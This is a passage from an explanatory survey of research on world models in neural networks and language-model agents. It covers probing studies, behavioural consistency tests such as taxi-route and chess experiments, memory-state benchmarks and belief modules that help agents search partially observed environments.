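Othello is also an awkward test because finding the board inside a network doesn't show that the network keeps a general record of its world. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, point out that a list of all the legal moves is enough to reconstruct most of the board. A network that kept only what it needed to predict legal moves would therefore still keep most of the board.

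To separate the two possibilities, they needed a task where the full state contains much more than the next action requires. They wrote one in which a language model moves objects between containers. The text describes the containers, their contents and the target arrangement, and may list moves already made. In one example, the agent is at a basket that holds a toy creature and a letter. Only the creature should stay there, so the best next action is to pick up the letter. A crown sits in another, distant basket.

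The researchers distinguished three ways of simplifying such a state. Each treats some different states as the same:

- A general simplification merges two states only if every action has the same reward and leads to the same simplified states with the same probabilities. An agent that keeps this much can still predict what its actions will do.
- A coarser one merges states if every action has the same long-term value in both, so that $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$. The agent can tell how good each action is, but not what will happen next.
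- The coarsest merges states that have the same best action. All the states in which the agent should pick up the letter count as one, wherever the crown is.

They trained probes for facts at each level on the activations of five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. Each dataset had 50,000 training examples. The easier tasks took as few as two actions. Models that performed reasonably well tended to preserve the facts relevant to the goal, such as which object to deal with next, at the expense of the full state and its dynamics. Models that performed close to chance preserved none of the levels well.

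The finding fits Agre and Chapman's view that most facts about a scene don't matter to the next action. It also agrees with Nayebi's theorem that an agent can forget any distinction that none of its bets depend on. A tester who queried such a model for the crown's location might get a poor answer even when the agent was doing its job well.

However, the probes read the activations only when the model was about to produce its next action. The description of the crown was still in the context, and current language models can draw on earlier parts of their context. The model may have left the crown out of its latest activations because it could retrieve that information later. These results are therefore better evidence about what a model's activations represent just before it acts than about what it could retrieve from its context if asked.

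### Following changes without simulating them

The obvious way to follow a key through a list of moves is to start with its first location and update that location after each move. Li, Guo and Andreas tested whether language models do this. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100.

These models have a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have calculated. If each layer handled one rearrangement, a sequence of 100 would need about 100 layers. But the rearrangements can be grouped in any way that keeps their order, since

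$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4).$$

A network can combine neighbouring pairs of rearrangements in one layer, then combine the results in pairs in the next. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements covered, so seven layers are enough for 100.

In this method, the activations partway through the network don't contain the state. After three layers, the activations at the fiftieth rearrangement summarise only the last eight rearrangements. They might show that whatever was in drawer 1 before them is now in drawer 3, but not where the key is. A tester who probed for the key at that layer would find little, even though the network was tracking it correctly.

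To find out which method the models used, the researchers ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. The number of positions they had to copy grew exponentially with layer depth, as it would if the model used the grouping method. The probe results also fit the grouping method, since the share of sequences whose final order the probes could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step simulation.

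Some models combined grouping with a shortcut. Every rearrangement amounts to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and counting the odd rearrangements shows whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. This rules out half of the possible final orders. Models that used the shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences. They could still get even or odd right at lengths where they got the order wrong, so they had some correct information about a state they could no longer identify.

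All the models were accurate on tasks up to roughly the length they had trained on, and much less accurate on longer ones. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Two models with the same score may therefore fail differently when a task gets longer.

The researchers trained these models specifically for the task and leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. They also caution that their measurements rule out some methods but don't prove that a model uses exactly the method that fits the results.

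### Belief states in activations

In Othello and the rearrangement task, the sequence of moves fully determines the state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied sequences that leave the state uncertain. They generated symbols from a process that moves among hidden states and trained a network to predict the next symbol.

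One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the process is should begin with a probability of 1/3 for each position. If the observer sees a 0 and then a 1, the random digit must come next. If the observer sees a 1 and then a 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit has an even chance of being 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next digit could not tell the two cases apart.

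The correct belief after each symbol follows from Bayes' rule, as in a partially observable environment, but with no actions to account for.

In the first experiment, the process had three hidden states. Each correct belief is a set of three probabilities, one for each state, and plotting these beliefs as points in a triangle produces a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities, and the result closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

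The second experiment used a process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. The researchers measured the distances between the network's representations of different beliefs. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between the next-symbol odds explained 31%. The researchers had to probe the activations from all the layers together, because the final layer no longer kept the beliefs apart.

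A network can therefore learn to represent a full belief state without being given the hidden states. Fitting a linear map shows that the beliefs are present, but showing that the network uses them requires an intervention. These networks also take no actions, whereas an agent has to account for the effects of its own. And the researchers knew every hidden state of these small processes in advance, which nobody does for an office or a website.

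### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Planning ahead therefore helps, and researchers usually associate planning with agents that have an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error and had no separate part for predicting the next state.

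The researchers used probes to look for concepts useful for planning and found that the network forms plans internally. They then changed these plans in the network's activations, which steered the agent's behaviour. They describe this as the first evidence from inside a network, rather than from its behaviour, that an agent of this kind can learn to plan.

Richens and colleagues' theorem does not settle whether an agent plans with the model that its choices encode. In the Sokoban player, however, the intervention shows that an internal plan affects what the agent does next.

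Finding plans inside the network doesn't show that it has a general world model, because it might form them with rules that work only in Sokoban, much as Othello-GPT seems to calculate its board from rules for particular squares. The whole board is also visible in Sokoban, so we can't tell from this result whether such a network would keep track of a box it could no longer see.

### Language-model agents in 2026

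Language models trained on general text may represent something without being able to use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that the representations a model forms from its context may not be accessible when it makes later predictions. As its title indicates, the paper is about getting models to use these representations by showing them a few examples. If that works, a model may use a fact under one prompt that it ignores under another, so a single failed test doesn't show that the model can't use the fact.

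In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how learning to predict an environment interacts with learning to act in it. Their main experiments used a seven-billion-parameter language model and ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and handles household objects. One kind of training rewarded the model for predicting the next observation, and the other rewarded it for completing tasks.

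| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 17.7% |
| Prediction only | 32.7% |
| Tasks only | 78.3% |
| Prediction, then tasks | 84.4% |

Training on tasks alone made the model worse at predicting the next observation, even though its success rate more than quadrupled. When it learned to predict observations before the task training, it kept most of that ability. The decline under task training alone doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the proof requires a much broader set of goals than household errands. The model also had to predict the next observation directly, without reasoning first, so it may have kept some knowledge that shaped its actions but that it no longer expressed well in this form.

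How the model learned to predict also mattered. The successful version rewarded predictions close in meaning to the real observation. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the model to reproduce observations word for word before training it on the task, the final success rate was 60.8%, lower than with no prediction training.

The researchers also edited the changes that training had made to the network's weights. Each change responds to certain patterns in the activations (its input patterns) and produces others (its output patterns). They first removed the 500 output patterns most important to the prediction training from the change made by the task training. The agent then succeeded on 91.7% of familiar kinds of tasks, compared with 87.0% before the edit. When they kept only those output patterns, its success rate fell to 60.4%. When they instead kept only the 500 input patterns most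 important to the prediction training, it was 83.6%. The two kinds of training seem to use much the same features of the situation in different ways.

That is consistent with an agent that uses one representation of its situation both to predict and to act. It doesn't prove this, because the shared patterns could be general features of the game's text rather than representations of particular facts about the state. The effect was weaker in a second environment, where keeping only the shared input patterns recovered 46.9% of the improvement, compared with 71.8% in ALFWorld.

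Intervening is much easier when the agent's state is explicit. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes learned programs that turn an agent's observations into a short set of named fields. For one ALFWorld task, the fields include the agent's location, what it is carrying and which places it has already searched. The researchers hid each of the eight groups of fields in turn and ran the agent again. Its success rate fell significantly for seven of them, by as much as 36.1 percentage points. This shows, without a probe, that the agent uses those fields. But the program discards each observation after updating the fields, so the agent can't recover the hidden facts by rereading its record. An agent that still had the full text might have managed without some of the fields.

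## Testing a model's behaviour for a consistent state

Outside testers usually can't read a commercial model's activations, but they can give it different histories and compare what it does next. If the model tracks the state, its behaviour should depend only on the state each history ends in.

### Two routes to the same corner

A hypothetical town has two rows of four street corners. The northern row is A, B, C and D from west to east, and E, F, G and H lie directly south of them. Two-way streets join neighbouring corners. A driver who starts at A can reach F by going east and then south, or south and then east. From F, the driver can go north, east or west but not south, and can go east twice but not three times. Any sequence of moves possible after one route is also possible after the other, because both end at F.

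Corners B and C are different, but a driver at either one can go west, east or south, so comparing single turns doesn't distinguish them. Comparing sequences of two turns does, because the driver can go east twice from B but only once from C.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, makes this general for any environment with finitely many states and fixed rules. If $L(s)$ is the set of continuations that are possible after history $s$, then

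$$s_1 \text{ and } s_2 \text{ lead to the same state} \iff L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

States that always allow the same continuations count as one state. The definition involves only histories and continuations, so a model could represent corner F in any way and still pass a test based on the definition.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used the theorem to define two measures for models that predict the next item in a sequence. Such models give nearly every item some probability, so the researchers counted an item as allowed if its probability was above 1%.

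- Compression uses two histories that lead to the same state, and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. A model that allows "east, east" after one route to F but not after the other fails.
- Distinction uses histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that really separate the two states which the model also treats as separating them. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that really do so. A model that allows "east, east" at both B and C has missed one.

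Checking that a model's next move is legal is not enough, because a model can choose legal moves almost every time while recovering almost nothing about the state. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole environment if it identifies exactly which moves are legal after every history, but nearly perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee this. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards, yet its distinction recall is zero because it ignores the board.

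### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on driving directions in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The street map had 4,580 intersections. The state was the current intersection and the destination. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between real taxi pickups and drop-offs, a second from routes that avoided simulated traffic, and a third from random walks around the city.

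The new measures suggested that all three networks had learned the map less well than two other tests implied. In one, the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time for journeys that weren't in its training data. In the other, a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from each network's activations.

| Training data | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
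|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of journeys that the network completed without an illegal turn.

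| Training data | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Routes with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest routes averaged about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect at most about a third of them. The first network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail.

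Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's directions. Their program kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false street only when the directions required one. The random-walk network's map still had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added such errors to correct directions at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random. The program built each map to fit the directions, though, so the network may contain nothing like it.

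### Othello and seating puzzles

The same measures gave very different results for the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction precision and distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 respectively, although a nonlinear probe could read more than 90% of the board's squares correctly from that network.

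Part of this gap could be unfair to the championship network. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games learns to give those moves low probabilities even when they are legal, and the test then counts them as forbidden. But detours also led this network to make illegal moves, which a preference for good moves can't explain. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other network.

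Vafa and colleagues tested general language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "Ann is in seat 1 and Cal is in seat 3", so a further statement should be possible after both or after neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the arrangement but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that for 79% of the states it gave inconsistent answers about at least one of five further statements. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53. The models could reason in writing before they answered, so having no chance to work out the arrangement doesn't explain their low scores.

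### How much consistency to ask for

The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after one route, and the pair failed if the network didn't allow even one of them after the other route. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of exposing a disagreement, half of all pairs would fail. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 could therefore reflect fairly rare disagreements. With a threshold of 0.01% instead of 1%, the network's compression score rose to 0.79, and it scored at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. Vafa and colleagues still consider the network incoherent at every threshold they tried, but it was closer to a consistent map than the main result suggests.

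That does not explain the shortest-route network's low score. Using 10 continuations instead of 30 raised its compression score only from 0.10 to 0.14, so most of its disagreements were easy to find.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to using a probability threshold and propose a simpler standard. A model is sound if it never makes an illegal move, and complete if it also allows every legal one. They cite theoretical work showing that no method can learn a model that is both sound and complete from examples alone, even for simple systems of rules, whereas soundness is achievable under reasonable assumptions. It is therefore fairer to require soundness than completeness. Detours test soundness because they count illegal turns.

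Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on chess games and had them play against a program that chose legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. On ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but all 24 could be led into illegal moves. The program got an illegal move from a network trained on 16 million human games in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Larger training sets made the networks more robust.

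The attacks also reveal a limit of probes. When they targeted a board probe instead, the networks with large training sets still made some illegal moves, and most of these were illegal even on the board that the probe read from the activations. So the networks' moves weren't always consistent with the board in their own activations.

### Learning from a few labelled examples

The tests so far examine a model on the task it learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked at how a model learns a new task. A small set of examples never fully determines what to predict for other cases, so the model's predictions for those cases show how it tends to generalise, which researchers call its inductive bias.

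In the small town, a tester could give every corner a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the model on the labels for a few routes. Suppose that "east, south" has the label 1. A copy that generalises by corner should also give 1 to "south, east", even if that route wasn't among the examples. The tester repeats this with fresh labels and a fresh copy each time, then calculates two scores:

- The score for respecting state measures how often a copy gives the same label to two histories that lead to the same state.
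- The score for distinguishing state falls if the copies keep giving the same label to histories that lead to different states.

A model that always answers 1 gets a perfect score for respecting state and zero for distinguishing it, so testers need both.

This inductive bias probe avoids the problem linear probes had with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. It depends only on whether two histories lead to the same state, so it doesn't matter which equivalent description the network uses. The tester still has to decide which histories count as leading to the same state, and that decision can reintroduce the tester's own categories.

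### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied their test to a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the output to be predicted was a simple function of this state, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. The copies often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states.

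They also trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. If the masses are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance is $r$, the correct law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

They then had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. For comparison, they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state and predicted from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

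The network clearly didn't generalise by Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also say that it behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That is harder to establish, because a formula search returns some formula even when the errors follow no law.

### A different state that is good enough

A model can fail these tests because it groups histories in a way that suits its task. Vafa and colleagues found evidence of this in Othello, where two different boards can allow the same legal moves. Copies of the model tended to treat such boards alike. A transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. A network trained to write out the whole board often got the board wrong but the legal moves right.

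In the small town, this would mean treating B and C as one place. A driver who remembered only that would soon get lost. But a transformer, like those Li, Cao and Cheung probed, can reread its whole input before each prediction, so it may not need a complete record of where it is.

A network can score low on the inductive bias probe and still have learned something about the board. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained one, given the same small datasets, did no worse, with 0.71 and 0.84. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both to tell which colour had more discs, the one that had already learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%. It had evidently learned something useful about the board from its earlier training, even though it didn't generalise according to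 the board when given a hundred examples.

The orbit network may have had a more basic problem. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It had learned only a rough version of this geometry, and it couldn't have calculated gravity without accurate distances. They trained new transformers on numerical coordinates, with noise added so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors.

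These networks' representations depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well; with only two, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, so testing only for forces would have meant rating the better predictor lower.

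Finding the force in the second network is less surprising than it sounds. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\vec a_t$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ a short time step, then

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two must therefore compute something close to the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. These simulations also kept the strength of the sun's gravity constant, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues read activations instead of repeating the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether either network would reuse its representation on a new task.

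Whether a substitute state is adequate depends on what the model has to do next. An ellipse is enough to continue an undisturbed orbit. If a passing star changed the planet's velocity, the old ellipse would be wrong, but the planet's current position and velocity would still be enough to predict its new path.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these networks learned from a single kind of sequence, so models trained on broad text may not fail in the same ways. The seating puzzles show that general models can be inconsistent too, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The full inductive bias probe is hard to run on newer commercial models because it requires training many copies.

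Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 observations of a planet's orbit, included the force for ten of them, and asked it to predict the rest without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test used only five solar systems and one long answer for each, so it is weak evidence about what the models could do with the same information in another form.

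*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test. People and AI models first explored 43 small grid worlds without being given a goal, then had to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when the rules had changed, or plan a way to reach a given arrangement. Scores depend only on behaviour, so the test doesn't penalise an unusual internal representation. The 517 human participants did substantially better than five frontier models of the time. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs, so part of it may come from what the models chose to observe.

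Training on a particular environment can produce much more consistent behaviour. *From Word to World* (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 language model to imitate a text environment by predicting what an agent would observe after each action, then checked whether sequences of actions that worked in the imitation also worked in the real environment. Consistency scores were 96%, 91% and 92% in three well-structured environments, but the model drifted in more open-ended ones. Scores often fell below 70% when a weaker agent, such as GPT-4o-mini, chose the actions. This resembles the effect of detours on the taxi networks.

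*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of distinction in language-model agents. The agents moved files that could be locked or unlocked. The test compared pairs of histories that were identical except that one ended with a message that a file's lock had been switched, without giving its new setting. An agent that tracks the state should treat the file differently after that message. A score of 0 means no net response in the right direction, and 1 means a correct change every time. Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11 when they acted without reasoning. When they reasoned first, they scored 0.33 and 0.31. The context contained every fact they needed in both conditions, but even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved a newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases.

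## Experiments with language-model agents that see part of their environment

An agent that moves a locked file may never have worked out that the file was locked, or it may have worked this out but failed to use it when choosing what to do. Its success rate would be the same either way. To distinguish these cases, some researchers compare an agent's description of the state with the true state, and others give the agent an explicit description of the state and check whether it does better.

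### Remembering a value that has changed

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a team has 1,600 documents to label and will therefore need five outside annotators. Some weeks later, the user mentions that there are now only 1,200 documents. If the user then asks how many annotators to hire and the assistant says five, its answer is out of date, even though it would pass a test of whether it can find an old statement.

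*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateMemBench, a benchmark built to separate this mistake from ordinary forgetting. It has 234 scenarios about research projects, shopping and personal finance. The 190 shorter ones have 18 sessions and typically about 165 turns. The 44 longer ones combine three threads over about 38 sessions and 600 turns.

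For each scenario, the researchers first generated a list of events, such as setting a value, making a temporary exception or withdrawing a decision. A program computed the true state, and so the correct answer, by replaying these events in order. A language model then turned the events into dialogue, and another program checked that every necessary fact appeared in the right session. The dialogue also states which facts depend on which, so a system doesn't have to infer, for example, that fewer documents might mean fewer annotators.

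The researchers also wrote short programs that answer using shortcuts. For example, one repeats the most frequent value, and another repeats a stated result without recalculating it. In every scenario, at least one of these programs gives a wrong answer, so the researchers know in advance which wrong answer to expect from a system that has lost track of the state, and can count it separately from other errors. In some scenarios the earlier decision still stands, which catches systems that discard old information too readily.

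With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B each gave the current answer only 14.9% of the time. The conversations were about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens (pieces of words) long and fit easily in a modern context, so the models didn't fail because of missing text. But the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and designed the scenarios to catch shortcuts, so the score doesn't measure how often these models would give outdated answers in ordinary use.

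Fan and colleagues' own method, StateMem, stores each fact as a separate record with links to the facts it depends on. When one fact changes, a fixed program flags everything linked to it, and the model recalculates the answer from the flagged records. DeepSeek reached 36.3% accuracy with StateMem, compared with 20.5% with the best alternative. The researchers also added a lighter version to six existing memory and retrieval systems, which gained between 32 and 67 percentage points. Some of that gain came from giving the model more text and computation. In a control that matched both, the organisation of the state accounted for 15 to 32 points.

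A similar problem appeared in a version of LongMemEval, an older memory benchmark, that puts every relevant fact in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Two language-model judges agreed that in 16 of those failures it had acted on an outdated or incomplete version of the state. This is probably an upper estimate, because human annotators put fewer failures in this category. The problem was most common in questions that combined several sessions, where it accounted for 10 of 14 failures, compared with 2 of 8 for questions about a single updated fact.

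Letting the model reason first didn't help. Its score on 50 of the questions fell from 84% to 76%, which could be due to chance. Reasoning did help Mouseli and Moayedi's agents notice that a file's lock had changed. Their agents had to apply one recent change, while many of the LongMemEval questions required the model to combine facts from conversations far apart.

### Sensible actions in the wrong state

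An agent with a mistaken picture of its situation can keep acting sensibly for some time. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, tried to measure this at each step of a task. They used fixed rules to infer from the agent's log what state it appeared to be assuming, and took the true state from simulators, databases or other records that came with each benchmark. They compared the accuracy of the assumed state, scored from 0 to 1, with whether the agent's next action was valid.

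The difference was largest in GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, where validity exceeded accuracy by 0.857 at the point where agents drew intermediate conclusions. The assumed states there were therefore at most about 14% accurate by this measure. In ALFWorld, the text game about household objects, agents tended to recover from mistaken beliefs. The results depend heavily on the rules for inferring an agent's assumed state from its log. If an agent writes little about its situation, applying these rules may count an error that it hasn't made.

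Vending-Bench (2025) shows how an agent's mistaken belief about its environment can affect a long run. Its agents manage a simulated vending-machine business, and the simulator keeps the true record of stock and deliveries. Some runs failed after an agent misread a delivery and tried to restock the machine, which would have been a good decision if the goods had arrived.

### Asking the wrong questions and ignoring the answers

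In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well language models in training asked helpful questions and how well they drew conclusions from the answers. A doctor, for example, can miss a diagnosis by failing at either.

In one task used by Zou and colleagues, an agent estimates how much a user cares about each attribute of a product by asking the user to choose between pairs of items. If one item is both cheaper and better made than the other, the user will prefer it whatever their priorities are, so the agent learns nothing from the answer. The researchers therefore counted a question as informative only if each item was better than the other on at least one of the relevant attributes. The simulated user's true priorities are fixed, so the researchers could also check whether the agent's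 estimate moved closer to those priorities after each answer.

In the other task, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient in order to choose among several answers to a medical question. The researchers counted the new clinical facts in each reply and recorded whether the agent's score for the correct answer rose relative to its score for the strongest wrong answer.

These measures can't fully separate the two abilities, because an agent that asks useless questions has nothing to learn from. So Zou and colleagues kept the questions and replies the same and changed only what updated the agent's beliefs. Asking informative questions was weakly associated with success when the agent, Qwen-2.5-7B, updated its own beliefs, and much more closely associated when hand-written rules or a stronger model updated them. The agent had often obtained useful information but failed to learn from it.

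This also interfered with training. The agent received a reward only for its final answer, so a good question earned no credit if the agent ignored the reply. Training therefore did little to improve its questions, and poor questions gave it few chances to practise using evidence. In MediQ, training raised the agent's score from 41.25 to 61. But when the researchers replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown", the untrained agent's score fell by 10.75 points and the trained agent's by only 5.5. The trained agent relied more on the opening description and stuck to its first judgment, so its higher score did not mean that it had become better at investigating.

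### A belief that the agent can consult

The most detailed study of giving agents an explicit state is *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It begins with the example of a driver who wants to change lanes but can't see whether there is a car in the blind spot. A simulator that predicts what will happen might generate several futures in which the lane is clear, whereas a belief state would show directly that nobody has checked the blind spot, which is a reason to look before changing lanes.

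To test whether this kind of information helps, they left the language models as they were and gave them a module to consult. Asking the module a question cost the agent none of its limited number of actions. The researchers used three text games:

- In ALFWorld, the agent can't see what a place in the house contains until it goes there.
- In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out elementary science experiments in a house with ten rooms.
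- In BabyAI, the agent finds objects in a small room by turning and stepping forward. It receives descriptions only of what is in its field of view.

For each game, the researchers listed the possible states, set the module's initial probabilities and programmed its update rules by hand. In ALFWorld, the module starts by giving equal probability to every place the game could have put the object. When the agent searches a place and finds nothing, the module updates the probabilities as in the example of the key in four drawers. If the agent asks where the spray bottle is, the module returns a list of places with probabilities, such as "cabinet 1 (0.14)".

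Kumar and colleagues compared four versions of each agent. The first had no help, the second could consult the belief, the third had a checker that warned it when a proposed action was impossible, and the fourth had both the belief and the checker. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two prompting methods.

Agents with both kinds of help did better than unaided agents in every case, and generally better than agents with only one kind. Sonnet 4.6 scored close to the maximum on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld without help, so the belief could only save it a few steps. In BabyAI, where Sonnet had more room to improve, the belief made it substantially more successful and efficient. The checker made little difference there, probably because Sonnet rarely attempted impossible actions. The researchers repeated the experiments three times with the smaller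 models but not with Sonnet, so we know less about how much its results would vary.

### Memory and belief

The module might have helped simply by remembering where the agent had been. To test this, Kumar and colleagues made a version that kept the same records of past observations but had no probabilities for things the agent hadn't seen. If the agent asked about a mug it hadn't found yet, this version could return only that the mug had not been observed. In tests with Llama and Qwen in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, memory alone helped in some settings, but the module with probabilities consistently helped more.

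In that example, after two searches, the agent remembers that drawers 1 and 2 were empty and believes that the key is equally likely to be in drawer 3 or drawer 4. Anyone who knows that there are only four drawers, and that they were equally likely at the start, can get from the memory to the belief by ruling out the two empty drawers. The belief contains more than the memory if the agent doesn't know which places are possible, if some are more likely than others, or if things may have moved since it looked.

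In ALFWorld, the module did have more information than the agent about where objects could be. The game puts each type of object only in certain types of place, and the researchers had built those rules into the initial probabilities. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. With only the checker, Sonnet used up its 30 actions searching the fridge, countertops, shelves, and many other places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With the belief, it received a list that left those places out. It tried the more plausible places on the list first, asked for an updated list, and reached the garbage can before running out of actions.

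ScienceWorld is an even clearer case, since objects there have few possible locations. The module can answer a question about orange juice with "kitchen (1.00)" before the agent has looked anywhere, so the agent gets its destination directly from the module.

Information like this is useful, but it differs from help with tracking what has happened. If Sonnet had started with the egg-placement rules, it might have done equally well without a belief state. The memory control doesn't settle this, because it removed both the placement rules and the list of remaining possibilities. A better control would give written placement rules to every version of the agent. If the belief state still helped, the benefit would have to come from working out and updating what remained possible.

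### When some places are more likely

Because the possible places in ALFWorld are normally equally likely, the probabilities add nothing to a list of places. Kumar and colleagues therefore changed the game so that a few places were much more likely than the rest. They ranked the possible places for each type of object and made the probability of the place with rank $k$ proportional to

$$k^{-1.25}.$$

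With ten possible places, the first has a probability of about 42%, the second 18% and the tenth 2%. An agent that searches them in order of probability finds the object after 2.9 searches on average, while an agent that searches at random needs 5.5.

The researchers compared agents that received the probabilities with agents that received the same places in random order without numbers. Both groups succeeded about equally often by the end, but the agents with probabilities completed tasks earlier. We would expect this if 30 actions are usually enough to search the places in either order. The unaided agents did worse than they had in the ordinary game.

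So language models can use probabilities to decide where to search. The experiment doesn't show whether they could work out those probabilities themselves, because the researchers chose the ranking and the agents could only learn it from the module.

### Sonnet in a small room

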